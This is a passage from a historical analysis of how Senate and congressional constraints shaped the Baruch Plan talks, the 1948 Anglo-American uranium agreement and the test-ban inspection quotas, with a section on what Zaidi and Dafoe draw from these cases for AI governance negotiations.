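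Baruch's team worried about enforcement from the start. On 5 April, the day before Baruch's service formally began, his associate John Hancock talked to Oppenheimer at Baruch's home. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock wrote that Oppenheimer believed Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules. Hancock doubted it. Germany and Japan had rearmed while everyone knew what they were doing, and he thought launching an atomic attack over a treaty violation would strain the country's morals. He called this the crux of the issue. Penalties fixed in advance would have been one way to address his doubt, which was about the American public's will to fight, not the Senate's willingness to ratify.

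Two days before presenting the plan, Baruch described it to senators in a secret session. A press caption accompanying the Truman Library's *Bernard Baruch meeting with Senators Brien McMahon and Arthur Vandenberg* (1946) reports that they assured him of support in Congress. He could therefore tell other governments that Congress would probably approve his terms, but he had no evidence from this assurance that it would reject softer ones.

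### The speech of 14 June

Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in New York on 14 June 1946. The commission consisted of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. Baruch argued that penalties had to be immediate because, once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto any punishment, including its own, so he asked them to give up the veto for this purpose only.

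Baruch made his main appeal to a constituency when he rejected a simple ban on the bomb, telling the delegates that the peoples they served would not believe in one. "If I read the signs aright," he said, the peoples wanted enforceable sanctions, "an international law with teeth in it" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He also said that the peoples of the democracies were not afraid of an internationalism that protected them, and that they would make heavy demands on governments that failed to provide an escape from war.

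Baruch's appeal to "the peoples" resembles the tied-hands tactic, but he invoked the whole world's public and used it to ask every government to give up more of its sovereignty. He named no term that the United States Senate would reject, and gave no vote count like the one American negotiators later gave Panama. A Soviet diplomat could not check his claim, and had little reason to accept an American's account of what Soviet citizens wanted.

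Baruch said that the United States was ready to contribute fully, "subject of course to our constitutional processes" and to a system of control that worked. He referred to those processes again, indirectly, in the thirteenth of his fourteen numbered points, which divided the release of information into steps. During the talks the United States would reveal only what delegates needed to understand its proposals. Further disclosures would depend on "the effective ratification of the treaty". Once the Authority existed, the United States would join the other members in giving it the information it needed, and would yield control of its own plants stage by stage.

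Point 13 protected the United States from having to move first, so its secrets would still be safe if the Senate or the Soviet government rejected the treaty. But Point 13 did not limit the terms of the treaty, so it did not tie Baruch's hands in Schelling's sense. It did show Moscow that Soviet negotiators would learn little about the bomb by prolonging the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet Union hoped to use the talks to learn as much as it could about the American programme.

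### Gromyko's answer and six months of deadlock

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft convention to outlaw the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. It would have required states to destroy all existing bombs within three months. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial processes, and another would consider policing and sanctions. The two governments disagreed on almost everything the treaty had to settle.

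| Matter | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Controls first; disposal of bombs at a late stage | Ban the bomb and destroy stocks first; controls afterwards |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them; from November, inspection within the Security Council system |
| Penalties | Set out in the treaty, immediate and certain | Set by each country's own laws |
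| Veto | None over punishment of violators | Kept for all atomic matters |
| Secrets | Released after ratification | Exchange through a committee from the start |

Most other delegations sided with Baruch at first. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent on the day of Gromyko's speech, reported that China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken for the American plan. Britain generally supported it and approved of penalties, but intended to seek changes. Canada agreed with Baruch about the veto, and advised the commission to settle how an authority would work before worrying too much about procedure.

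During these talks, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after Connecticut senator Brien McMahon. It became law on 1 August 1946 and appears as Public Law 585 in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act barred the exchange of information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. The bar also applied to Britain, and this affected the uranium bargain of January 1948.

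The Act was the kind of constraint Schelling described, a public law that the president could not waive. Unlike Truman's promise to Vandenberg, it also bound his successors. But Truman and Baruch had already ruled out the early disclosure that it prohibited. Gromyko had asked for an exchange of technical information, and after 1 August the Act prevented anyone in the executive branch from promising even a small part of it in return for a Soviet concession on inspection.

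Three weeks later Baruch's team met American military officers in New York. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) shows how the delegation used Congress when no foreigners were present. Baruch said that Senators Vandenberg and Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the foreign relations committee, had been "most emphatic" that control should proceed by stages, and that the idea was also deeply embedded in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. An admiral recalled that Vandenberg had insisted on having the United Nations resolution clarified, and that Byrnes had then defined the stages to keep a balance of security among the members.

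Nobody at the meeting cited the Senate to justify the rest of the plan. Hancock said the delegation did not intend to compromise its basic principles, because the plan was the minimum that would work. When Gromyko had accused the Americans of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Hancock had avoided the word "compromise" in his answer so as neither to confirm the accusation nor to imply that he would bargain. Baruch said he would be interested in another plan only if it were stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the talks to be so open and patient that world opinion and American scientists would be sure to support the United States if the Russians refused.

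The officers raised a second domestic constraint. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. He wanted a final opinion from the Joint Chiefs of Staff before anyone made that commitment. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not decided whether any bombs should remain in the world. The delegation's negotiating partners could not be sure what the United States would give up at the end of the process, even if the Senate approved the treaty unchanged.

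Some critics at home thought the plan too hard on the Russians. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained in a letter to Truman that the plan's stages favoured the United States, because the Russians would have to reveal their uranium while the Americans kept their knowledge of the bomb. The letter became public in September. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch and Wallace met but reached no agreement, since Wallace did not believe he had misinterpreted any facts. Byrnes, who was at a conference in Paris, wanted Truman to show other governments which policy was his own, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. TIME's *This Great Endeavor* reported that Connally and Vandenberg were openly indignant at Wallace's attack on Byrnes.

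Wallace made it harder for an American negotiator to cite domestic pressure. A cabinet member who argued in public for softer terms gave Moscow a reason to think that American policy might change if it waited. His dismissal and the senators' anger both made the American position look firmer, but the Soviet position on the Authority and the veto did not change.

In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies". Lindsay concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs.

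Acheson too had lost patience, in his case with Baruch. On 2 November he spent three hours explaining his views to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Acheson's opinion that no automatic sanction against a great power was possible. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would split into two blocs and there would be war, with or without a clause about the veto. Acheson said that by stressing enforcement, Baruch had got the United States into "an insoluble problem". One of Baruch's associates was sick of the issue, and his staff were looking for a way out through the Charter's article on self-defence.

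Baruch now wanted a vote that would isolate the Russians. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position. The officials nevertheless decided not to dissuade Baruch. They wanted to avoid a final break with Moscow but also wanted the vote to show Soviet resistance to international control.

By December only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown, according to TIME's *The Inflexibles*. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, all wary of the Soviet Union, had indicated that they disliked American inflexibility. Baruch then made what *TIME* called his first concession, accepting a Canadian amendment that sent his proposals back to a working committee. The committee was to respect the American principles but match the wording to a General Assembly disarmament resolution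 that mentioned neither punishment nor vetoes.

It turned out to be a small one, since the final report still recommended that no country should have a veto over punishment for violations. Kihss (1946) reported that the commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, though the Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December. In his letter accepting Baruch's resignation, Truman (1947) called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. Baruch had left his post on 4 January, saying his task was finished.

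The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action on it. The Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House of Representatives, the commission issued two more reports and admitted a stalemate in the second, in May 1948. The talks were suspended in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

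### Was the Senate a source of leverage?

The Senate's constraint was real on one matter, the release of information before safeguards existed. Senators objected to it and, in December 1945, forced the president to promise that safeguards would come first. Congress wrote a similar rule into law eight months later. Baruch inherited this demand and could not have conceded it.

The evidence suggests that Baruch himself was responsible for the provisions on automatic penalties and the veto. Acheson told Ross that Baruch had added them, and he blamed Baruch and his staff for the trouble that followed, without mentioning Congress. Hancock's April note and Zaidi and Dafoe's list of motives fit this account. When Baruch cited Connally and Vandenberg in August, he was discussing the plan's stages, not penalties or the veto.

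Baruch's personal preference for punishment could still have become a constraint. Once he had told the world that punishment lay at the heart of the matter, a treaty without it would have required him to change his mind publicly or resign. Senators who relied on his judgement might then have voted against the treaty. In that case his speech would have shrunk the American win-set, as a leader's public promise does in models of bargaining. The Senate never voted on a treaty, so nobody can say how many senators would have followed him. The assurance senators gave on 12 June shows only that they liked the plan he described.

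As far as the record shows, hardly anyone who negotiated with Baruch conceded anything because of the Senate. The Soviet position did move once. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Foreign Minister Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, that the Soviet side had a weak case because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for saying nothing about international control, and suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces this exchange through cables from Stalin's personal papers.

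Molotov explained the change to Stalin as a way to win an argument at the United Nations. The new bodies would also have stood within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the change did not meet the main American demand. Public criticism seems to have done more to bring about the change than any American claim about ratification.

Britain, Canada and the Netherlands are a better case for leverage, because they disliked Baruch's tactics but still voted for a report that contained his rule on the veto. However, they already agreed with most of the plan, and the Canadian amendment had given them something. American power may also have influenced them, or the prospect that a Soviet veto would keep the report from taking effect. The State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations*, a collection of documents on the talks, includes separate informal meetings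 with French, Canadian and Australian delegates in July and August. If Baruch's team cited the Senate to persuade foreign governments, it most likely did so in those private meetings. Even then, it would have been pressing governments already close to the American position, while the outcome depended on the Soviet vote.

The American and Soviet win-sets probably never overlapped. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Molotov and Stalin followed the talks closely, but Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Sobolev told Lindsay at the time and with the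 resources the Soviet Union was putting into the project.

Some Americans had expected this. In April 1946 Oppenheimer told Hancock that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible" with the Russian one, and that the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether the Russians wanted to cooperate. In June the American ambassador in Moscow told the State Department (1946) that inspection was the basic issue.

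If Baruch had dropped the penalties and kept the veto, the Soviet Union would still have had to let foreigners own and run its atomic plants while it was building a bomb and the United States kept its own. If the United States had instead accepted Gromyko's order of steps, it would have destroyed its only bombs before anyone had inspected a Soviet mine. The Senate would surely have rejected that treaty, but so would Truman, Byrnes and Baruch. The least the United States would accept was therefore more than the most the Soviet Union would concede, even before the Senate raised the American minimum.

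The Senate had more influence inside the American government. It affected the interpretation of the Moscow communiqué, the choice of negotiator and the timing of disclosure. Baruch's standing with senators also helps explain why officials who thought his policy mistaken did so little to change it, though they had other reasons to let him have his vote. In Putnam's terms, the domestic table changed what the United States offered, but there was no bargain at the international table for it to improve.

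### Rival readings of the failure

Historians disagree about who was to blame for the failure, and their answers affect what can be learned from the case about ratification. The Department of Energy's history mostly blames the Soviet side. It describes a debate "in name only", in which Moscow never expressed any intention of negotiating seriously, though it adds that Washington gave no thought to concessions on the plan as a whole. On this reading, a more flexible Senate or a different negotiator would have made no difference.

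Williams (2005) gives equal weight in *The Quick and the Dead* to growing American faith in the monopoly. Byrnes treated the bomb as a trump card in his meetings with the Russians, and Groves thought the Russians would need another decade or two to build their own. Baruch himself came to believe that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". If so, belief in a long monopoly shrank the American win-set, because the Americans thought they could do without an agreement and so refused to compromise. The belief was wrong, since the first Soviet test came only four years after the first American one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

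Some historians go further, including Shane Maddock, whose *Nuclear Apartheid* Zaidi and Dafoe cite as an alternative view. He thinks Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. The notes of the August meeting partly support this, since Groves was already planning how to look reasonable after a refusal. But Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's advisers, opposed even discussing an alternative plan, because people would then suspect that the Americans had deliberately made an unacceptable proposal and really wanted an alliance against Russia. He would hardly have needed to guard against that suspicion if everyone in the room had known it to be true. The plan could also have been both sincere and tactical, since Oppenheimer had advised making an honest offer that would also work as a test.

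Wu's study for Congress criticises the Americans for relying too much on a technical control plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. This fits how Baruch's team thought about the limits of the negotiation. The team knew in some detail what two senators wanted, but it discussed Moscow mostly as the party it would be refusing.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. U.S.-Soviet relations had been worsening since early 1945, the two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and each used the talks for propaganda. They think the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of success by mid-1946. They also describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the order of the plan's stages. The United States would give up little at first while the Soviet Union revealed its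 resources, so the Americans could abandon the process halfway without losing much. Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think that veto was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

The hidden veto also matters for ratification. Soviet planners had to consider what would happen if the Senate approved the treaty and a later Congress or president stopped carrying it out halfway. Baruch's assurance of Senate support did not remove that risk, and the McMahon Act gave them another reason to worry about it because it left Congress to judge whether safeguards were effective.

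### What Zaidi and Dafoe draw from it for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study for people who expect to negotiate over artificial intelligence. They treat the Baruch Plan as evidence about how governments behave when a new technology frightens them, but warn against using its outcome as a forecast. It is a single case, one large shock could have changed the outcome, and historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet side.

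Their most hopeful finding is that officials can take radical proposals seriously. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have placed a whole industry under an international body, and within three months it became the basis of official American policy. It helped that the bomb was so destructive that ideas which would once have looked naive now seemed reasonable, and that the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy.

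Support for such proposals can also be thin and vanish quickly, and people back them for different reasons, some of them cynical. Zaidi and Dafoe think that winning over realists, who judge policy by national power and interest, may be crucial to making international control policy. Baruch brought the plan an audience in the Senate that scientists could not have reached, but he also toughened its terms, especially on the veto, which Gromyko would not give up. A government that recruits a hawk to reassure its legislature may find that the other side cannot accept the hawk's terms.

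They also find that policymaking in these years was muddled and strongly influenced by domestic politics and short-term aims. The evidence on Baruch supports this. Truman delayed the appointment in the hope of a law, then filled the post without one. The State Department explained the stages differently to the Soviet Union and to Vandenberg. In October and November, the officials responsible for the policy disagreed with the man presenting it. A foreign government would have struggled to work out the true American limits because the Americans had not settled them.

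Several differences make the analogy weaker for AI. States owned and paid for the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies develop most AI. A president negotiating over AI therefore faces companies with lobbyists and access to Congress, which barely existed for atomic energy in 1946. Knowledge of AI is also more widely spread, so the president has less of a monopoly to bargain with. The dangers may be harder to see in advance, so legislators might feel less pressure to ratify than they did after Hiroshima.

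Zaidi and Dafoe also think that verification was easier for nuclear technology, because other countries can detect tests and control the supply of materials with relatively little disruption to industry. Yet inspection was the issue that most divided Washington and Moscow in 1946, even though uranium was scarce and traceable. But Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less completely. If that is right, there may be an agreement that both sides could accept, and a legislature's limits could then affect its terms.

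## The Anglo-American uranium bargain of January 1948

While the United Nations talks on atomic energy stalled, the United States settled a separate dispute with Britain, its partner in building the wartime bomb. On 7 January 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of atomic weapons and its share of two years' uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In return it received a promise of limited technical information. Two Republican senators had pressed for these concessions, and one had threatened to propose conditions on American economic aid if Britain refused. Pressure from the Senate could affect the terms because London and Washington both wanted a deal, unlike Moscow and Washington in 1946.

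### The consent clause and the Congo ore

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each promised not to use the weapon "against third parties without each other's consent". Britain gave its consent before the United States bombed Japan in 1945, but Congress did not know about the consent clause.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department summary Arneson wrote some years later, lists the other wartime terms. The American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from atomic energy after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. A Combined Policy Committee, which included Canada, supervised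 the partnership, and a Combined Development Trust bought uranium ore, most importantly from the Belgian Congo.

In July 1946 the partners agreed to split new ore equally. Britain had no plants yet to use its half, so its stock grew to about 3,250 tons by late 1947. Meanwhile, the American bomb plants needed more ore than they were getting.

The partners also disagreed about sharing information. In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this covered help with building production plants, but Truman said it covered only basic science. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but held back information that would benefit Britain. The McMahon Act then gave Washington a legal ground for refusing. In *The Ambassador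 in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, Douglas (1947) reported that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said there was a feeling in London that the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. Douglas answered that American law prohibited full exchange.

### What the senators learned

The same Act required the new American Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". In December 1946 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, asked the State Department to tell Congress about the wartime agreements, without result. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record that in February Acheson promised the British and Canadians that, if he had to tell Congress, he would give them notice so far as possible, so that they could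 inform their own parliaments at the same time.

*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, describes how the news came out. On 5 May 1947 the joint committee learned that half of the Congo ore was going to Britain, and Senator Connally was astonished to hear that the British knew how to make a bomb. A week later Acheson told the committee about the consent clause. Arthur Vandenberg, who now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the joint committee, were outraged. They suggested to the administration that Britain give up its share of the ore in return for financial help. In August Hickenlooper wrote to Secretary of State George Marshall that the existing agreement was "intolerable".

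In June Marshall had proposed the aid to Europe that became the Marshall Plan, and his department did not want to trade it for uranium. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947), George Kennan, the head of policy planning, argues in September that the aid had to stand on its own merits and that the United States would face severe criticism if anyone discovered it was bargaining with relief. The three secretaries agreed. But the Commission's forecasts showed that American plants could run at only a fraction of capacity without the stock in Britain and the British share of Congo production, so the administration wanted the ore as much as the senators did.

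On 16 November Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the two senators that he intended to scrap the consent clause, move most of the British stock to the United States and limit future British supplies to what Britain could use. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Vandenberg wanted to be able to say that the United States would get strategic materials for its aid. According to a note added the next day, Vandenberg found the plan sound but would be "constrained to propose conditions" on aid to England if Lovett did not achieve it. At a second meeting ten days later, Vandenberg said he would accept no arrangement that required the United States to consult another country about using the bomb.

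### Congress as an argument

Lovett believed that the uranium clauses senators wanted in the aid law would anger Europe and probably bring in no ore. On 24 November, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy* (1947), he told his colleagues that there was strong feeling in Congress for them. He thought no British government could sell uranium, or pledge it as collateral, for a sum that would hardly relieve its financial crisis. South Africa, the most promising future source, was not in the aid programme.

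His warning to London was correspondingly mild. Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, asked Marshall to tell Bevin that the talks were urgent, because some members of Congress were concerned about uranium in connection with European aid and the department had brought its timetable forward. Ambassador Douglas passed this on, and reported in a telegram of 13 December that he had explained to the British diplomat Roger Makins how important it was to keep the subject out of congressional debate. Makins replied that his government would find it very hard to accept any proposal implying that Britain was an unsafe place to keep uranium. Douglas had only a short, unsatisfactory conversation with Bevin, who was ill and busy.

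Lovett repeated the argument when the Combined Policy Committee met in Washington on 10 December. According to the State Department minutes, he said the timetable had been sped up to keep atomic matters out of the debate on aid. Hewlett and Duncan add that he raised the possibility that Congress would intervene if the three governments did not settle their differences. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and one of the committee's secretaries, was a Soviet agent, so Moscow may have learned about the negotiation before most of Congress did.

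Lovett was using Congress as a deadline. In these documents he did not tell the British that the Senate would reject a particular tonnage, or that aid depended on uranium, a claim that would have contradicted his department's policy. The British could work out for themselves what might happen if uranium came up on the Senate floor while the Senate was considering their aid.

The two sides agreed on the information paper within two days and on the wartime agreements without much trouble, but they fought over ore. The American team asked for all the ore produced in 1948 and 1949 and a large part of the British stock, on the principle that each country's reserves should last for the same length of time. Makins and his colleague Gordon Munro had authority to discuss only 1948 production and some British-owned ore still in the Congo. *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948)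 reports that their instructions were not to ship "a single pound" of the stock in Britain. The two men found the American proposal too complicated to explain by cable, so they went home to present it, and London accepted.

Lovett explained the outcome to the joint committee on 21 January. He said that the Americans had described their uranium shortage and argued that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered, and that the Canadians had supported the American case in London. He did not credit pressure from Congress, although Hickenlooper, the committee's chairman, might have liked to hear that it had helped. But Lovett had reason to promote his own department's work, and an ally can accept a security argument more easily than a threat to its aid.

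### The terms

| Matter | Before | From 7 January 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb | Each country needed the other's consent | No consent needed |
| Congo ore | Equal shares of new ore | All production in 1948 and 1949 to the United States |
| Ore stored in Britain | A stock of about 3,200 tons | Britain keeps a working reserve; the rest can cover an American shortfall |
| Commercial uses | President could set limits for Britain | The limit lapses with the Quebec Agreement |
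| Information | Broad wartime promises, which Washington read narrowly | Nine areas, each subject to approval and to national law |

The agreement limited how much the Americans could draw from the British stock by capping their requirements at the lower of two operating levels that their own experts had calculated, and it allowed for later review. The Americans also obtained 250 tons that had been on their way to Britain.

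The nine areas of information included health and safety, extraction chemistry, research uses of radioisotopes and the design of natural-uranium reactors. Lovett told the committee that the arrangement seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the United States stood to learn more than it gave. The members of the Atomic Energy Commission approved the list only on the understanding that it named general fields and that the Combined Policy Committee would have to approve each exchange within them.

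### A form that needed no vote

The agreement was recorded as minutes of the Combined Policy Committee and titled "modus vivendi", meaning a working arrangement. Lovett told the joint committee that his lawyers regarded a modus vivendi as informal and temporary, and that American practice did not require Senate approval for one. The agreement would serve until an international convention on atomic energy existed. Entering it as minutes also avoided registration with the United Nations, which would have made it public. Britain had proposed the same device in April 1946, but the American members rejected it because they thought the United Nations Charter would still require them to report the change.

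The State Department was ready to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that it could offer more information. Lilienthal had recently come through a hard fight in Congress, and he also feared that a new bill would bring delay and might reopen the question of civilian control. He and the Commission's lawyer, Herbert Marks, proposed to rely on the Act's existing wording, which required the Commission to control information so as to "assure the common defense and security". They argued that the law permitted an exchange with Britain if it improved American security.

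Two senators in effect ratified the agreement. On the morning of 7 January Lovett showed the documents to Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, who were pleased, and the three governments approved them that afternoon. The full joint committee heard the results two weeks later. Avoiding a vote spared both governments a public quarrel over ore and aid. It also left Britain with an American promise that was not backed by any change in American law, although Britain had given up the ore and the consent clause immediately.

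### What Britain received

The exchange began in February 1948 with a few areas that nobody considered sensitive. In March Maclean told the Americans that Britain was developing atomic weapons, and in May the defence minister announced it in Parliament. Three American experts then visited British laboratories and reported that the planned reactors would mainly make plutonium, the explosive in one type of bomb. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner most reluctant about the agreement, argued that the exchange was now helping Britain to build the bomb.

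The news should not have surprised anyone who had taken part in the negotiations. Bush pointed out in *British Plutonium Production*, a memorandum to Forrestal, that the uranium allocation rested on a report listing two British reactors for producing plutonium. Lovett agreed that Britain was keeping its side of the bargain. In July the Commission approved an exchange on reactor materials over Strauss's dissent. Its staff then set off a crisis by authorising Cyril Smith, a metallurgist who had worked on plutonium for American bombs, to discuss the basic metallurgy of plutonium with British scientists. On 21 August Lilienthal announced in New York that the three countries were cooperating again in limited areas, although he had just heard from a fellow commissioner that the programme was in serious trouble.

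In a later summary, Arneson wrote that information continued to pass in the nine areas, but that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked, which he blamed on the Atomic Energy Act. The ore arrangement worked as the Americans had hoped. They consistently received most of the available uranium, and British stocks fell to what current operations required.

The agreement had promised exchange only so far as each country's laws allowed, so this was not quite involuntary defection. Strauss and the other commissioners disagreed while applying the same law, so the Act cannot have been the only obstacle.

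### Was the constraint real, and could Britain check it?

Vandenberg's threat was genuine. He made it to Lovett in private, and Lovett described the mood in Congress to American colleagues in much the same terms he later used with the British. Vandenberg could also carry it out, since the aid programme needed legislation and he chaired the Senate committee that would handle it.

It is less clear what the two senators would have settled for. In December, while the Americans waited for London's answer, Hickenlooper said he would have preferred Britain to keep no uranium, but he was broadly content with the terms on offer. Neither senator seems to have fixed a minimum tonnage. London might therefore have kept somewhat more ore without losing their support, though the Commission's needs would still have limited what the Americans could accept.

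The consent clause was the term that mattered most to Vandenberg, and giving it up was probably Britain's smallest concession. Early in 1947, months before the senators had heard of the clause, Makins told Acheson that he saw no objection to ending it as part of a larger settlement. He was speaking for himself, but the State Department wanted to end it too. The senators made its removal urgent and ruled out a compromise that would have replaced consent with consultation. Britain did resist on uranium, where the senators' threat and the American shortage both added to the pressure, and the documents don't show how much each contributed.

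British officials could read the Atomic Energy Act and follow the public debate on aid, but they could not easily check what two senators had said in closed meetings about a secret agreement, so they had to take Lovett's word. Even the Act was less clear than it looked. Acheson (1947), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, told the ambassador in May that officials were studying whether the law would let them use information "as a counter" in dealings over ore. Four weeks later Douglas told Bevin that the law prohibited full exchange. That was true, but Bevin could not tell from it how much partial exchange Washington might find lawful once it needed something. In November, when American officials wanted British uranium, they read the Act as allowing more exchange.

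After the agreement, Britain had little reason to trust American promises more than before. The British and Canadian negotiators disliked the title "modus vivendi" because diplomats usually used it for arrangements between adversaries who had to get along. Edmund Gullion, the State Department official who suggested it, privately thought it accurate. In July 1948 Lovett worried that the British would learn of the split within the Commission and suspect a change of policy. These are American impressions, and Lovett had also told Congress that the talks produced a "remarkably good atmosphere". But Bevin had complained in 1947 that Washington was not keeping its wartime promises, and a year later the agreement that replaced them was already in difficulty.

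The administration gave Congress an earlier say in the next round. Nonproarchive's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (2023) summarises a State Department memorandum from May 1949, when the ore allocation was expiring, that recommended getting the joint committee's approval before any final agreement. The senators' objection to the consent clause also outlasted the bargain. When Attlee came to Washington in December 1950 and the two governments discussed a public statement on atomic weapons, Lovett reminded Truman how strongly Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had pressed to end the clause, according to the State Department record.

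## Inspection quotas in the nuclear test-ban talks, 1958–1963

Lovett never told the British how many tons of uranium would satisfy the Senate, but Britain settled anyway. Similar vagueness did more harm in the talks on banning nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held on and off from 1958 to 1963. American negotiators said the Senate would not accept a full ban without inspections on Soviet territory. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted this and offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten, and later seven. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 provided for no inspections and left underground tests legal.

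### Why a full ban needed inspectors

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere by collecting its radioactive debris, and one under water by its sound, which travels for thousands of miles. An underground explosion may leave no sign abroad except a tremor. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a network of control posts that could police a ban. American underground tests that autumn suggested that the scientists had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes.

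In January 1963 the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, told Soviet negotiators that experts had known since 1958 that they could detect a test of about 50 kilotons (equivalent to 50,000 tons of TNT). The argument was about tests below 5 kilotons, or even below 2. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, he added that British scientists could not positively identify every event even above seismic magnitude 4.0. An Anglo-American statement of April 1962, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, said that instruments could record a disturbance and locate its probable centre, but in "a great many cases" could not show whether it was natural. Determining the cause in those cases required an on-site inspection.

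Soviet officials replied that each country's own seismic stations were enough, since the United States had registered every Soviet test. They also suspected that inspectors would spy. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union withdrew an earlier offer of inspections in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, doubted that Khrushchev would accept more than one or two inspections a year, and thought he would probably accept none. Thompson's telegram, in another State Department *Editorial Note*, describes Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to find his missiles.

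A yearly quota was a compromise between inspecting every suspicious tremor and inspecting none. Its value lay in deterring secret tests. Suppose instruments pick up 60 unexplained tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections give them a 23 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site, seven give them 47 per cent, and ten give them 61 per cent. Inspectors would do better if they could pick out the more suspicious tremors, and worse if they visited a test site but found no evidence. Seismologists could not say whether a 23 per cent risk was enough to deter a government, because that depended on how much the government feared exposure.

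### Twenty against three

The Americans tried to derive their inspection quota from science. Arthur Dean, the lawyer who led the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament conference, explained the method in a letter to William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Soviet scientists had once claimed that their country had no more than 60 unidentified seismic events a year, and American scientists thought there were many more. The United States asked for one inspection for every five events. That meant 12 inspections if the Soviet count was right, and up to a maximum of 20 if there were 100 or more events.

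By late 1962 Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting tests, had improved the instruments, and Dean lowered the figure to between eight and ten inspections. At one inspection for every five unidentified events, that would correspond to 40 to 50 events. Seven inspections would correspond to 35 events, and the Soviet figure of three would correspond to 15.

| Date | Western demand (a year) | Soviet offer (a year) |
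|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None; earlier offer withdrawn |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | Disputed: two or three, or none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
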